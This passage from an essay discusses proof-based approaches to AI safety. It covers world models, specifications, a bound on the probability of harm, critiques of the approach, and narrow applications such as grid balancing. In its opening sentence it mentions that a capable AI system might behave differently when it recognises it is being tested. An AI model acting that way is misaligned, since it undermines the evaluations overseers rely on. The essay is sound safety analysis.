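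The case for extending this starts with testing, which is even more limited for a very capable system because the system might behave differently when it recognises a test. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to give quantitative arguments for safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for powerful AI. The world model can be probabilistic, or deliberately cautious where knowledge is missing, so it doesn't have to be perfect. The specification can be limited to one task, so nobody has to write down all human values first. AI can also help to write the models and proofs. People would not need to trust the AI that found a proof, just as the monitor in certified control doesn't rely on the program that selects the lidar points being correct.

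Critics doubt the first two parts more than the third. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. The threats people worry about most involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which no existing model describes in enough detail. Even with such a model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use it.

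The effect on the guarantee is easy to calculate. Let ε be the probability of a violation that the proof allows. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + probability that the world model is wrong + probability that the specification omits the harm.

If ε is one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the limit is no better than 1%. A much smaller-scale example from Or is a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, including a margin, but can reliably see only 0.8 m ahead because of an obstruction. If its map is out of date and shows a clear aisle, a flawless proof based on that map would let it drive on. AI that writes better proofs would reduce ε without correcting the map.

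Specifying the safety boundary is a separate difficulty. Everyone agrees that the gap between a car and an obstacle should stay above zero, but there is no such agreed boundary for an AI system that advises a government or runs a company. People disagree about whether a persuasive political message or a mass redundancy is a harm, and more measurement won't settle the disagreement. Such a system may also have no safe state. Switching off an AI that allocates hospital beds could be as dangerous as stopping an aircraft's engines, unless staff are ready to take over.

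Supporters can reply that much useful work is narrower than this. Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme that started under Dalrymple in 2024, aims at tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have equations for the flows and agreed limits on voltage and frequency. Software also suits the approach, because a program's specification can often be exact and much of its surroundings is other software. Such proofs exist for the seL4 kernel, although they too assume that the hardware works as described. The critics' objection therefore applies less to tasks with measurable limits than to the general-purpose systems that the proposal was meant to make safe.
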